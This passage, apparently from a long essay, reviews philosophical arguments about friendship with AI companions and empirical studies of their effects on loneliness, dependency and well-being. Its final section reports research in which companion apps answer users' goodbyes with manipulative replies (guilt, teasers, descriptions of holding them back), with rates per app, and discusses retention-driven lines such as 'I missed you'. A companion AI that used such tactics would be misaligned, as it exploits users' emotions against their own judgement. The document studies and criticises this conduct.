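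He calls the general principle ethical behaviourism. In *Ethical Behaviourism and the Moral Risks of Human-Robot Relationships* (2021), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he says that behaviour is sufficient evidence of the mental properties on which a relationship depends, but he does not claim that the mind is nothing but behaviour. How closely a robot must resemble people depends on how bad a mistake would be. If wrongly accepting it would be very bad, it should match people in many ways, across different settings and repeated tests. If wrongly rejecting it would be worse, a few similarities might be enough.

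One objection is that friendly behaviour isn't the same as friendship. Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, imagines that Ala acts as a perfect friend to Pia only because her high status protects his own. However well he behaves, this motive means he is not a good friend to her. Danaher could agree, because his claim is about what we can know. He could add that Ala would probably reveal his motive if Pia lost her status.

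Klingsheim's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that current AI systems behave as if they cared although we know they can't. People are capable of goodwill, and when they lack it, their behaviour usually shows this sooner or later. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, compares dealing with such systems to watching a play, where the actors may be entirely convincing but the audience knows that they are actors. In the same way, knowing that a language model produces its replies by predicting likely text undermines its warm words as evidence that it cares.

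A little probability shows why this need not be a double standard. Behaviour changes the odds that someone has goodwill according to

$$\frac{P(\text{goodwill} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{no goodwill} \mid \text{behaviour})} = \frac{P(\text{goodwill})}{P(\text{no goodwill})} \times \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goodwill})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{no goodwill})}.$$

Suppose that half of the people who wish Teresa well would keep up ten years of visits and favours, but only 2% of those who don't would. If someone does keep them up, that multiplies the odds that they wish her well by 25. A chatbot has learned from human writing and from raters' approval, so it would probably produce warm replies whether or not anything in it wished her well. If warm replies are equally likely either way, even a thousand of them leave the odds unchanged.

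Some critics point to how a machine is built, and Danaher replies that such evidence itself rests on behaviour. Scientists learned which brain processes matter for pain partly by observing how people and animals behave. But nobody had trained those people and animals to imitate creatures in pain, so their behaviour was more informative than a chatbot's.

The formula also limits what the critics can conclude. If behaviour is weak evidence either way, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the odds we start with, and those come from what we know about how the system was built. Prvulovich thinks feelings cannot be made out of statistical prediction. That is plausible for present systems but not proven, because knowing what developers trained a model to do still leaves open much of what happens inside it.

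### Friends who stop performing

Danaher and others who defend robot friendship draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday social life to acting. A waiter smiles at customers he dislikes, and friends pretend to be interested in each other's dull stories. They argue that if people can be friends despite these pretences, a robot that plays the part well should count as a friend too.

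Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, thinks this misreads the sociology. She looks at research on "passing", in which people hide a stigmatised identity to get better treatment. When a gay man who passes as straight at work tells one colleague the truth, he stops playing a character and begins a friendship. Coggins argues that all friendships require honest disclosure of this kind, and that a robot can only go on performing because it has no experiences and so no life to disclose.

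Coggins shows that Goffman's work is a poor foundation for robot friendship, because people in his account also spend time offstage. But disclosure may not be necessary for every friendship. Two men who have fished together for thirty years and never discussed their pasts may well be friends. A chatbot can also tell Teresa true things about itself, such as which company trained it. But it would tell anyone who asked and risks nothing, whereas the man who stops passing trusts one colleague with information that could hurt him.

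### Asking less of friendship

Other defenders of machine friendship reject the first premise. Ryland holds that friendship requires only mutual goodwill, and that other features, including equality, empathy and shared activities, make it stronger. In her examples, Bill, a work friend, offers goodwill and shared activities. May, a pen pal, offers goodwill, empathy and a sense of equality. Sam, an old friend, offers nearly everything. Ryland counts all three as real friends, to different degrees, and she thinks a person can already have a weak friendship with a social robot.

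Ryland's view describes human friendship well, but it doesn't show that a machine can meet the threshold for friendship. She notes that the Alexa voice assistant will always discuss dinosaurs with her, but rightly denies that this shows an interest in dinosaurs. By the same reasoning, a robot's constant help doesn't show that it has goodwill.

In *Human-AI friendship*, Weijers and Munn (2022) go further and argue that friends don't need to feel anything for each other. Someone overcome with grief at a friend's loss may be less useful than a calmer person who turns up and helps. People with depersonalisation disorder may be unable to feel love, yet still know that they value their families, and it would be harsh to say that they can't be friends. On this view, friendship requires only that both sides have positive intentions towards each other and find their interactions mostly rewarding.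 A con artist who spends months charming a victim fails the first condition, and two kind colleagues who bore each other fail the second.

Weijers and Munn think that thousands of users of the companion app Replika already meet both conditions. They argue that a chatbot programmed to benefit its user has a positive intention and that users' good ratings can count as rewards for it. They answer the objection that the chatbot is only programmed to be friendly by arguing that genes and upbringing also determine whom people come to care about.

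That reply answers the objection about origins well. The examples about feelings give weaker support to the case for chatbots as friends. A person with depersonalisation disorder still has beliefs, values and a life of their own, so saying that they lack strong feelings is very different from saying that a program has an intention because it has a goal. If a goal and a stream of ratings were enough for friendship, a music service that learned to choose songs Teresa liked would be her friend as soon as she became fond of it. Prvulovich adds that a nurse or teacher can have good intentions and rewarding interactions with someone without being their friend. We also want our friends to have chosen us in particular.

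Weijers and Munn's con-artist test may also exclude some chatbots. They suggest that a companion's main or only goal may be to benefit its user, but its maker may have trained it to keep people subscribed. *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* (Munn and Weijers, 2025) also defends such friendships against the charges that they are unequal and displace human ones, but neither defence shows that a particular product's goal is to benefit its user.

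Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that Teresa can't be a friend to the chatbot. To be one, she would have to care about its good for its own sake, and software has no good of its own. An app works well or badly only in relation to somebody's purposes, whereas an animal can live well or badly regardless of what anybody wants from it. This difference is also an objection to Kate Darling's comparison of robots with pets, because an owner can do something for a dog's sake, even though the dog may not love its owner as a person would.

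Weijers and Munn point out that people care about rivers and restored cars for their own sake. But wanting a car to survive differs from wanting life to go well for it. Replika users who ask how their companion is feeling and try to cheer it up seem to want its life to go well. If Lott and Hasselberger are right, there is nothing there that could benefit from the users' kindness, however sincere it is.

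Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson keep the demanding definition of friendship but propose that designers aim for something less, which they call "as-if friendship". They want social AI to imitate enough of a friend's behaviour, including criticism, to help users become better people, while users still recognise it as a machine and do not feel friendship for it. They mainly worry that people who get used to obedient machines may treat one another worse. They consider this likely but do not test it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies made people less willing to make amends, which offers some indirect support for chatbots that can disagree.

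### A user who knows it feels nothing

Suppose Teresa is certain that the chatbot feels nothing but looks forward to talking to it anyway. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, would call this a "quasi-friendship". She argues that friendship requires mutual love and recognition, which present robots can't provide. Some people in quasi-friendships are deluded, because they hold a certain kind of belief that the robot is their friend. Others knowingly make believe that it is, as if playing a game. Hornsby thinks that neither kind is inherently bad and that both may be valuable to some people, though less so than human friendship. She also thinks they would have no place in an ideal life.

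If Teresa is making believe, she has no false belief to correct, much like Weizenbaum's secretary. With many users it is harder to tell, such as the Replika user who said their AI companion was real to them. People's behavior outside the game may be a better guide than what they say. A child who plays hospital with a doll doesn't call an ambulance. Teresa would no longer just be playing if she turned down a weekend with her sister because she thought the chatbot would miss her.

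"Delusion" is also too strong for some people who sincerely call a chatbot their friend. Someone who has read Weijers and Munn might know exactly how the chatbot works and think that friendship requires no feelings. That person may be wrong about friendship without being deluded about the chatbot. The mistake that matters for Teresa's decisions is believing that the chatbot loves or misses her.

Philosophers would disagree about whether a chatbot is a friend to a woman who spends her evenings talking to it. Weijers and Munn could call it her friend, Hornsby would call it a quasi-friend, and Lott and Hasselberger would say that she can't befriend it. But they could all agree on all the facts about what she does, what she believes and how she feels the next morning.

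### A system that might feel something

The question of friendship changes if nobody knows whether the system can feel. Danaher's *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds* starts with Blake Lemoine, who lost his job at Google after claiming in 2022 that its LaMDA program might be sentient. Danaher suggests comparing the harms and benefits of the two possible mistakes, separately for moral status and for friendship.

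We can misjudge moral status by mistreating a being that matters or by giving moral concern to one that doesn't. Many philosophers consider the first mistake much worse. Danaher is less sure, because people may have only a limited amount of concern to give. He cites a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues in which about 1,000 Americans placed various people, animals and parts of nature within a circle of moral concern. About a third put animals or nature ahead of stigmatised groups of people, and the total concern people assigned was much the same whether they favoured humans or nature. Danaher accepts that this is only one study, with an unrepresentative sample. He also argues that we could reduce the risk of mistreating artificial beings by not creating ones whose moral status is in doubt. He therefore leans towards denying artificial beings high moral status.

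For friendship, Danaher leans slightly the other way. Time spent on a false friend might have gone to a real one, and the company behind the machine may use it to spy on the user. But many people are lonely, and wrongly dismissing a possible friend could deprive them of something valuable. He cites evidence that people with more friends tend to be healthier and live longer. That evidence is about human friends, so it can't show that a machine that may not be a friend would bring the same benefits.

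The two conclusions are hard to reconcile, as Danaher acknowledges. If Teresa treats a system as a possible friend in the highest sense, she has to care about its good for its own sake, and she can't consistently do that while assuming it has no interests worth protecting. Anyone open to friendship with a system that may or may not have a mind should be at least as open to the possibility of wronging it.

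Klingsheim describes what that wrong might be. Anya buys an AI companion called Em, who can form her own intentions and comes to care for Anya. Then Anya sells Em because she wants a new car. Klingsheim thinks the sale looks sinister because Em has the capacities that would make her a friend. A being with those capacities is much like a person, and a person whom others buy and sell is a slave. So a companion that can care, as a friend must, is in a position that would compromise any friendship.

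Some creatures that feel aren't wronged by being unable to leave. Most people don't think owning a dog is slavery if the dog lives well, even though its owner bought it and keeps it behind a fence. Klingsheim's argument applies to a system with intentions of its own, but a system might have simple feelings without such intentions. The question would then be whether its life with Teresa was good for it, as with the dog.

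A manufacturer might try to avoid the problem by designing Em to want only Anya's company, so that nothing frustrates Em's wishes. But if the seller chose those wishes so that Em would never object, her contentment is poor evidence that the arrangement is fair. Weijers and Munn's comparison with genes and upbringing doesn't remove this worry, because genes don't shape a person's desires to suit a customer.

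Preventing a companion from leaving would wrong it if it had a will of its own, perhaps even if its makers had ensured that it wanted to stay. If it feels and wants nothing, keeping it wrongs nobody. In cases between these, asking the system helps little, since it may have learned both "I want to stay" and "let me go" from human writing. Some precautions take little effort, such as letting it end an abusive conversation. The companion is also less valuable to Teresa because it can't leave. She values her oldest friend partly because that friend could spend the evening elsewhere but chooses to spend it with her.

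### Friendship and the user's good

Whether the chatbot is Teresa's friend is a separate question from whether it is good for her. A true friend who drinks with her may ruin her health, and a diary may help her for years. Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher of well-being interviewed in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, thinks that chatbots can't be ideal friends because they don't care about us, but that they can be fun, give useful advice and help some people talk to others. She also fears that agreeable companions will tempt people away from more difficult human company, especially young people who are still learning how relationships work. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that robots can't be virtue friends but can still let children practise virtues.

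These are largely predictions about effects, and they have to be tested against evidence from users. But the definition of friendship affects how to count one of those effects. If a chatbot is a friend, and Teresa sees less of her sister because she is talking to it, she has exchanged some of one relationship for another of the same general kind. If the chatbot isn't a friend, she has less friendship than before, even if she is no lonelier.

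Some proposed limits depend on whether a machine can be a friend. The philosopher Alexis Elder, writing on the blog Dance of Reason (2016), says that we should avoid manufacturing "false friends" until robots are capable of real friendship. If Weijers and Munn are right that some chatbots already are, this limit no longer covers them. Elder also recommends designs that are unlikely to fool people, such as Paro, a robot seal for patients who rarely meet real seals. That advice doesn't depend on a theory of friendship, because its only premise is that someone might wrongly believe that the machine loves them.

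Weijers and Munn, who think a machine can be a friend, suggest that a company closing a companion service may have to warn or compensate its users, because it could in effect be killing their friends. Even if they are wrong about friendship, any company that has encouraged people to depend on its product every evening owes them some notice before withdrawing it.

Limits on features that monopolise people's attention also do not depend on whether a machine can be a friend. Klingsheim objects to such features even if friendship requires only behaviour, because a person who tried to keep Teresa from her other friends would be a bad friend or not a friend at all. Coggins's concern that robots pass what users tell them to the manufacturer does not depend on the question either. A rule against selling companions that might have wills of their own depends on whether they could be wronged, and it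 would apply even to a companion that nobody had befriended.

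## What studies find about the effects of AI companionship

Researchers study whether AI companions are good for people by asking users how lonely they feel, how often they see other people and how they feel when the conversations stop. The results look contradictory at first, partly because some studies measure loneliness right after a chat and others months later.

### Relief that doesn't build up

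The most favourable evidence comes from short experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it helped them. A later review, De Freitas's *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), adds that the companion did better than journaling or a task-focused AI assistant, and that it worked mainly by making people feel heard.

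In one of these studies, which lasted a week, people felt less lonely after each day's session with the companion, but the benefit did not build up from day to day. Such temporary relief can still be worthwhile.

A longer experiment at the University of British Columbia tested for a lasting change in loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students each spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although the researchers had designed it to be an ideal supportive friend.

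De Freitas objects that the students in the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The meeting may well have helped, but the chance of running into someone again on campus is part of what a human stranger offers, so removing it would make the comparison less realistic.

The value of a companion also depends on what else is available. At eleven at night, Teresa probably doesn't have a friendly stranger who has agreed to text her every day as an alternative to the chatbot. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, compares chatbots to potato chips in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Someone who is starving and has nothing else should eat them, but they shouldn't replace better food.

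### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship, in two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. In the larger trial, 2,028 people talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

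The researchers varied the model's warmth by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. They first trained a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that makes replies more relationship-seeking when added to the activations. If $h$ stands for the activations and $v$ for the vector, the adjusted model works with

$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual. At $\lambda = 1$ it jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own and acts as if it were invested in the user. At $\lambda = -1$ it is cold and formal. The trials used five versions between these extremes. Written instructions could also make a model warmer, but users can override them more easily, and the degree of warmth is harder to set precisely.

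Each person was randomly assigned a version of the model and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. Whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations was also randomized. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones in the four-week trial, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' ratings | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first talk | +11 |
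| How engaging the model was, twentieth talk | +4 |
| How helpful the model was | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14 |

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he hardly enjoys any more. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. As a sign of wanting, they asked each week how sad people felt when conversations ended.

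Over the month, people found the warm models less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, so the warm models' lead shrank. Sadness at parting grew with all versions, slightly faster with the warm ones. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially with the warm models. This makes the fading novelty more worrying than it would be in a human friendship where the friends came to understand each other better.

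Sadness is an imperfect sign of wanting, since people can be sad at the end of a holiday without feeling driven to book another. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. The researchers therefore also tested behaviour by offering people extra time to say goodbye. In the four-week trial 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

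Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI had risen or fallen. They describe 23% as showing signs of dependency, because these people wanted the AI more while liking it less. That percentage alone is weak evidence of dependency, since random changes in two unrelated ratings would put about a quarter of people in each of the four groups. The difference between versions of the AI is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

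Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, about $\lambda = 0.5$, and were lower at full strength. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off when a machine is effusive or claims to have lived a life, because this goes beyond what they expect of it. Teresa may like hearing that her companion missed her, but be put off if it describes a childhood she knows it never had. The researchers also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own at $\lambda = 0.28$. That is not far below the level at which attachment peaked, and models were becoming warmer.

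Using a warmer model for four weeks did not improve people's psychosocial health. Users of warm and cold models had the same average emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a sizeable average benefit or harm from warmth unlikely over a month. Warm models lifted people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but this effect faded.

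This result concerns warmth, so it doesn't show that talking to AI has no effect. There was no group without AI, and the closest comparison was with people who had only one conversation, though people were not randomly assigned between the two trials. Compared with them, people who discussed personal matters for a month were no better or worse off emotionally, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off. Within the four-week trial, where topics were randomly assigned, people who discussed personal matters also ended up marginally worse off than those who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations). Perhaps going over the quarrel with her sister every evening would help Teresa less than talking about something else.

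Letting the model remember earlier conversations had no detectable effect on psychosocial health, so a lack of memory is less likely to explain why the chatbot failed among the UBC students.

### Trials that compare companions with something else

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group felt a stronger need for company, support or someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

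People who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike reported a bigger and more positive effect on their relationships with family and friends. But their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health did not change more than anyone else's. They may have overestimated the chatbot's influence, or the questionnaire may not have measured a change they noticed. People who most wanted company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, but loneliness made no difference.

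The trial also gives little support to the idea that companions are especially habit-forming. Of the people who answered a survey four weeks later, 22% had used Replika again after the trial, compared with 62% for the word games. Nobody in the trial had sought out a companion, so this result applies more to the average person than to someone who downloads Replika because they are lonely. An earlier study by Croes and Antheunis, which Guingrich and Graziano review, is consistent with this. Its 118 participants talked to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks, liked it less as time went on and did not come to regard it as a friend, although Mitsuku was much worse at conversation than today's chatbots.

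A larger trial shows how easily the choice to use a chatbot can be mistaken for an effect of using it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or to speak with a neutral or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Neither the mode nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. An early version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported that voice and topic made small differences, but the revised abstract does not.

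People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, with a range from one minute to nearly 28. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who became lonelier in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Across the whole group, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. The study had no comparison group that didn't use AI, so it can't rule out that the holidays or the season caused these changes.

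### Following users for a year

Longer studies track how people use chatbots of their own accord. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people took part, 979 of them answered all four surveys, and between 26 and 30% were using chatbots socially at any one time. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so this group is broader than people with an AI companion.

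People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This suggests a vicious circle, but chatbot use predicted later isolation only when Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn thinks the broader measure reflects a stable self-image that chatbots would be slow to change. The single question may also be a noisier measure, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

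In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people who had already chosen a companion. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the other 331, the number who described the relationship as companionship rose from 173 to 217.

People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who used them intensively a year later had slightly lower well-being. The researchers then tested whether less contact with other people could account for this. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of personal contact went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the link through lost company:

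$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02.$$

The effect is a fiftieth of a standard deviation, far too small to notice in any one person. It could hardly ruin a typical user's well-being, but the average could be this small even if the companion badly harms a few people.

The link between sustained AI companionship and lower well-being may not be causal. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, personal contact and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. If Teresa's closest friend moved abroad, she would see fewer people, feel worse and probably talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot did her no harm. After the researchers accounted for later use, use at the start had no significant link to well-being a year later. Readers could therefore easily mistake the subtitle's claim that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being for a forecast.

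Dropout adds to the uncertainty. About 63% of the original users did not complete the second survey, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. At the start, those who returned had tended to use chatbots less intensively and to be less happy. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but could do so only for those they had measured.

### Whether "attachment" and "addiction" are the right words

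De Freitas argues that people form attachment relationships with AI companions, in the sense psychologists first used for infants and their carers. In such a relationship, people want to stay close to the other party, turn to it for comfort, feel distress when separated from it, and draw enough security from it to explore the world.

De Freitas's evidence for the first three signs is fairly strong among people who use companion apps. Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. When asked to imagine losing various things, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology. They expected to mourn only a beloved pet more. When Replika removed a feature for erotic role-play, users' posts on Reddit became sadder, and some wrote as if the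 companion they knew had gone. De Freitas concedes there is much less evidence for the fourth sign, that a companion helps people live the rest of their lives.

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that none established true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026). Liking a chatbot, using it often and going to it for reassurance are not enough to establish either. Use becomes problematic when people lose control of it, let it crowd out other priorities or carry on despite real harm.

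The review is not exhaustive, and its selection had to be reconstructed because the original search records were lost. But its complaint fits other research. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction in 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions. They acknowledge that they inferred these signs from the posts and diagnosed nobody. One sign was using a chatbot to improve one's mood, which people also do with music. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales of "AI dependence" may confuse needing a chatbot emotionally with needing it for work. Teresa, for example, might score highly on such a scale because she uses a chatbot for her delivery notes.

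The dispute is partly about how many signs are enough. Kirk's trial shows that warmth can increase sadness at parting, one of the four signs, but not that people lost control of their use. The Replika trial suggests that most people can stop easily. Some committed users do seem attached to their companions, and the grief at losing one is real, but the evidence that even these users are addicted is weak.

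Users may grieve for a lost AI companion even if another could take its place. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a plain new chatbot once a week. By the third week, the users saw it much as they saw their own companions. Hwang and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone would have accepted it as a replacement.

### Who seems to gain and who seems to lose

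People who want immediate comfort and have nobody to give it seem to benefit most clearly. Others use a chatbot to prepare for contact with people. In an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for an unrelated task. De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion reported greater well-being and felt closer to their university than students without it.

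People who feel close to an AI can feel cared for and still be lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who talk to AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it mostly as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded to it. The closer groups felt much more cared for and connected in the relationship, but closeness was only weakly linked to how lonely they felt in general. Many felt close to the AI without believing it had a mind.

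People with few human contacts may be at greater risk. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) describes an earlier survey of Character.AI users that linked companionship to greater loneliness, particularly among users with small social networks. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* adds that people who confided more in chatbots were worse off, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with feeling better. Confiding in chatbots may have made them worse off, or they may have confided more because they were already in trouble, and a survey taken at one time can't show which. In the Replika trial, the 31 more vulnerable participants reported no greater effect on their social lives than the other 47 in their group, though the sample is too small for this to be reassuring.

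The people who might gain or lose most are largely missing from the experiments. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. The trials by Kirk, by Guingrich and Graziano, and by Fang studied adults, so they provide little evidence about teenagers. The people in Sahandi and Banks's data averaged 5.5 hours a week with AI, about nine times as long as Fang's participants. No experiment discussed here lasted longer than six weeks, and assigning a lonely teenager to a year of heavy use would be unethical.

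Even a large trial can miss a rare but serious harm. If a companion drove one user in 10,000 into a serious crisis each month, a month-long trial with 2,000 people would have about an 82% chance of seeing no such case. Among millions of users, the same rate would mean hundreds of crises a month. Researchers seldom have access to the conversations in these cases, which are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is turning to court documents and to simulated conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Court documents can show how a relationship went wrong, but not how often that happens, and simulations cannot show whether a companion relieves loneliness, because artificial users do not feel lonely.

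Almost all of this research also collects answers only from users. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends time with an AI companion instead of family or friends, those people lose company too. If a study found Teresa no lonelier after a year, researchers would still have to ask her sister whether she had lost Teresa's company.

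## Deception, manipulation and the design of companion systems

A companion chatbot that leaves Teresa no lonelier may still wrong her by deceiving her or by playing on her feelings to keep her talking. People can be deceived about a companion even when they know it is a machine. Teresa has always known this, but if the chatbot prints "I missed you" when she comes back after a week away, the message could still mislead her about whether it can miss anyone.

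### Deceiving someone who knows it is a machine

*In The Hands Of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) makes the well-known objection that robot carers deceive old people. Robots can't love anyone, they argue, so people who feel cared for by a robot are deluded. They think we have a duty to see the world as it is, though they consider failing in it minor. Their weightier reason is that people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are. Most of us would refuse to swap our lives for a convincing simulation of better ones. A robot that makes people happy through a false belief therefore doesn't give them what they want, and anyone who sets out to make them happy this way treats them as objects to be managed.

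Sparrow and Sparrow discuss users like Teresa in a footnote, where they say that people who know what the robot is may enjoy it, but only as they might enjoy an interesting view from the window. This now looks too dismissive, since many of the users surveyed by Sahandi and Banks felt close to an AI without believing that it had a mind. Sparrow and Sparrow could reply that the delusion may be "preconscious", a reaction to the robot's behaviour that never becomes an explicit belief, but people who cry at a death in a film aren't deceived about whether the actor is alive. Coeckelbergh's *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (2017) compares the illusions that machines create to stage magic. Agreeing to be fooled by a magic trick doesn't mean agreeing to have one's belongings searched while it is performed.

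In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception. A robot may mislead people about the outside world, for example by exaggerating an illness to sell them treatment. It may pretend to have a feeling or capacity. Or it may hide a capacity, for example by turning its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

Danaher doesn't count most feigning by robots as deception. Under his ethical behaviourism, a robot that consistently acts as if it cares doesn't deceive anyone merely because it is a robot. He is much more concerned about what a robot hides. Friends and relatives owe each other loyalty, and he thinks a robot sold as a friend should meet the same standard. He calls it betrayal if the robot secretly works against its user for somebody else. He therefore recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve.

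"I missed you" seems to fail even Danaher's lenient test if it is read as a report of a feeling. A dog that misses its owner waits by the door, but an ordinary chatbot does nothing about Teresa between her messages, so nothing it did during her week away matched the sentence. A user who takes the sentence literally has a false belief, but Teresa doesn't take it literally, so it deceives her no more than "Yours sincerely" does in a letter from her bank.

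The sentence could still hide something from her. Suppose the company kept the greeting because it found that users greeted this way return more often. Teresa would take it for a pleasantry, and she could know that the chatbot is a machine without knowing that the greeting is meant to retain customers. "Betrayal" may be the wrong word for what the chatbot does, since Danaher's argument assumes that people can have something like a friendship with a robot. But the company can betray her trust whether or not the chatbot is her friend.

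The model may have picked up the greeting from human writing without anyone choosing it. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception doesn't require intent and is wrong when it does harm. This approach is useful to designers because a company can find out which sentences its users believe and change those sentences, whatever their origin.

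### Influence without a lie

Unlike deception, manipulation doesn't have to give someone a false belief. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes it as intentionally, and often covertly, exploiting a weakness in how somebody makes decisions, for instance by stirring emotions that conflict with their considered judgement. Rational persuasion uses truthful and fair arguments instead, and coercion leaves a person no acceptable choice.

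A companion can therefore manipulate Teresa with true statements. It might accurately tell her, "We have talked every evening for forty days," solely to make her feel that going to bed would spoil something. Even if she knew exactly what kind of system produced the sentence, she could still feel reluctant to stop talking.

The word "intentionally" is as hard to apply here as it is to deception, because a model may learn such lines without anyone asking for them. But if a company measures a line's effect on users and keeps the line because it works, the company intends that effect.

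### What happens when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when users try to leave. Users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative. In some replies, the companion tried to make the user feel guilty about leaving. In others it hinted at something interesting to come, and in a few it described physically holding the user back.

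| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

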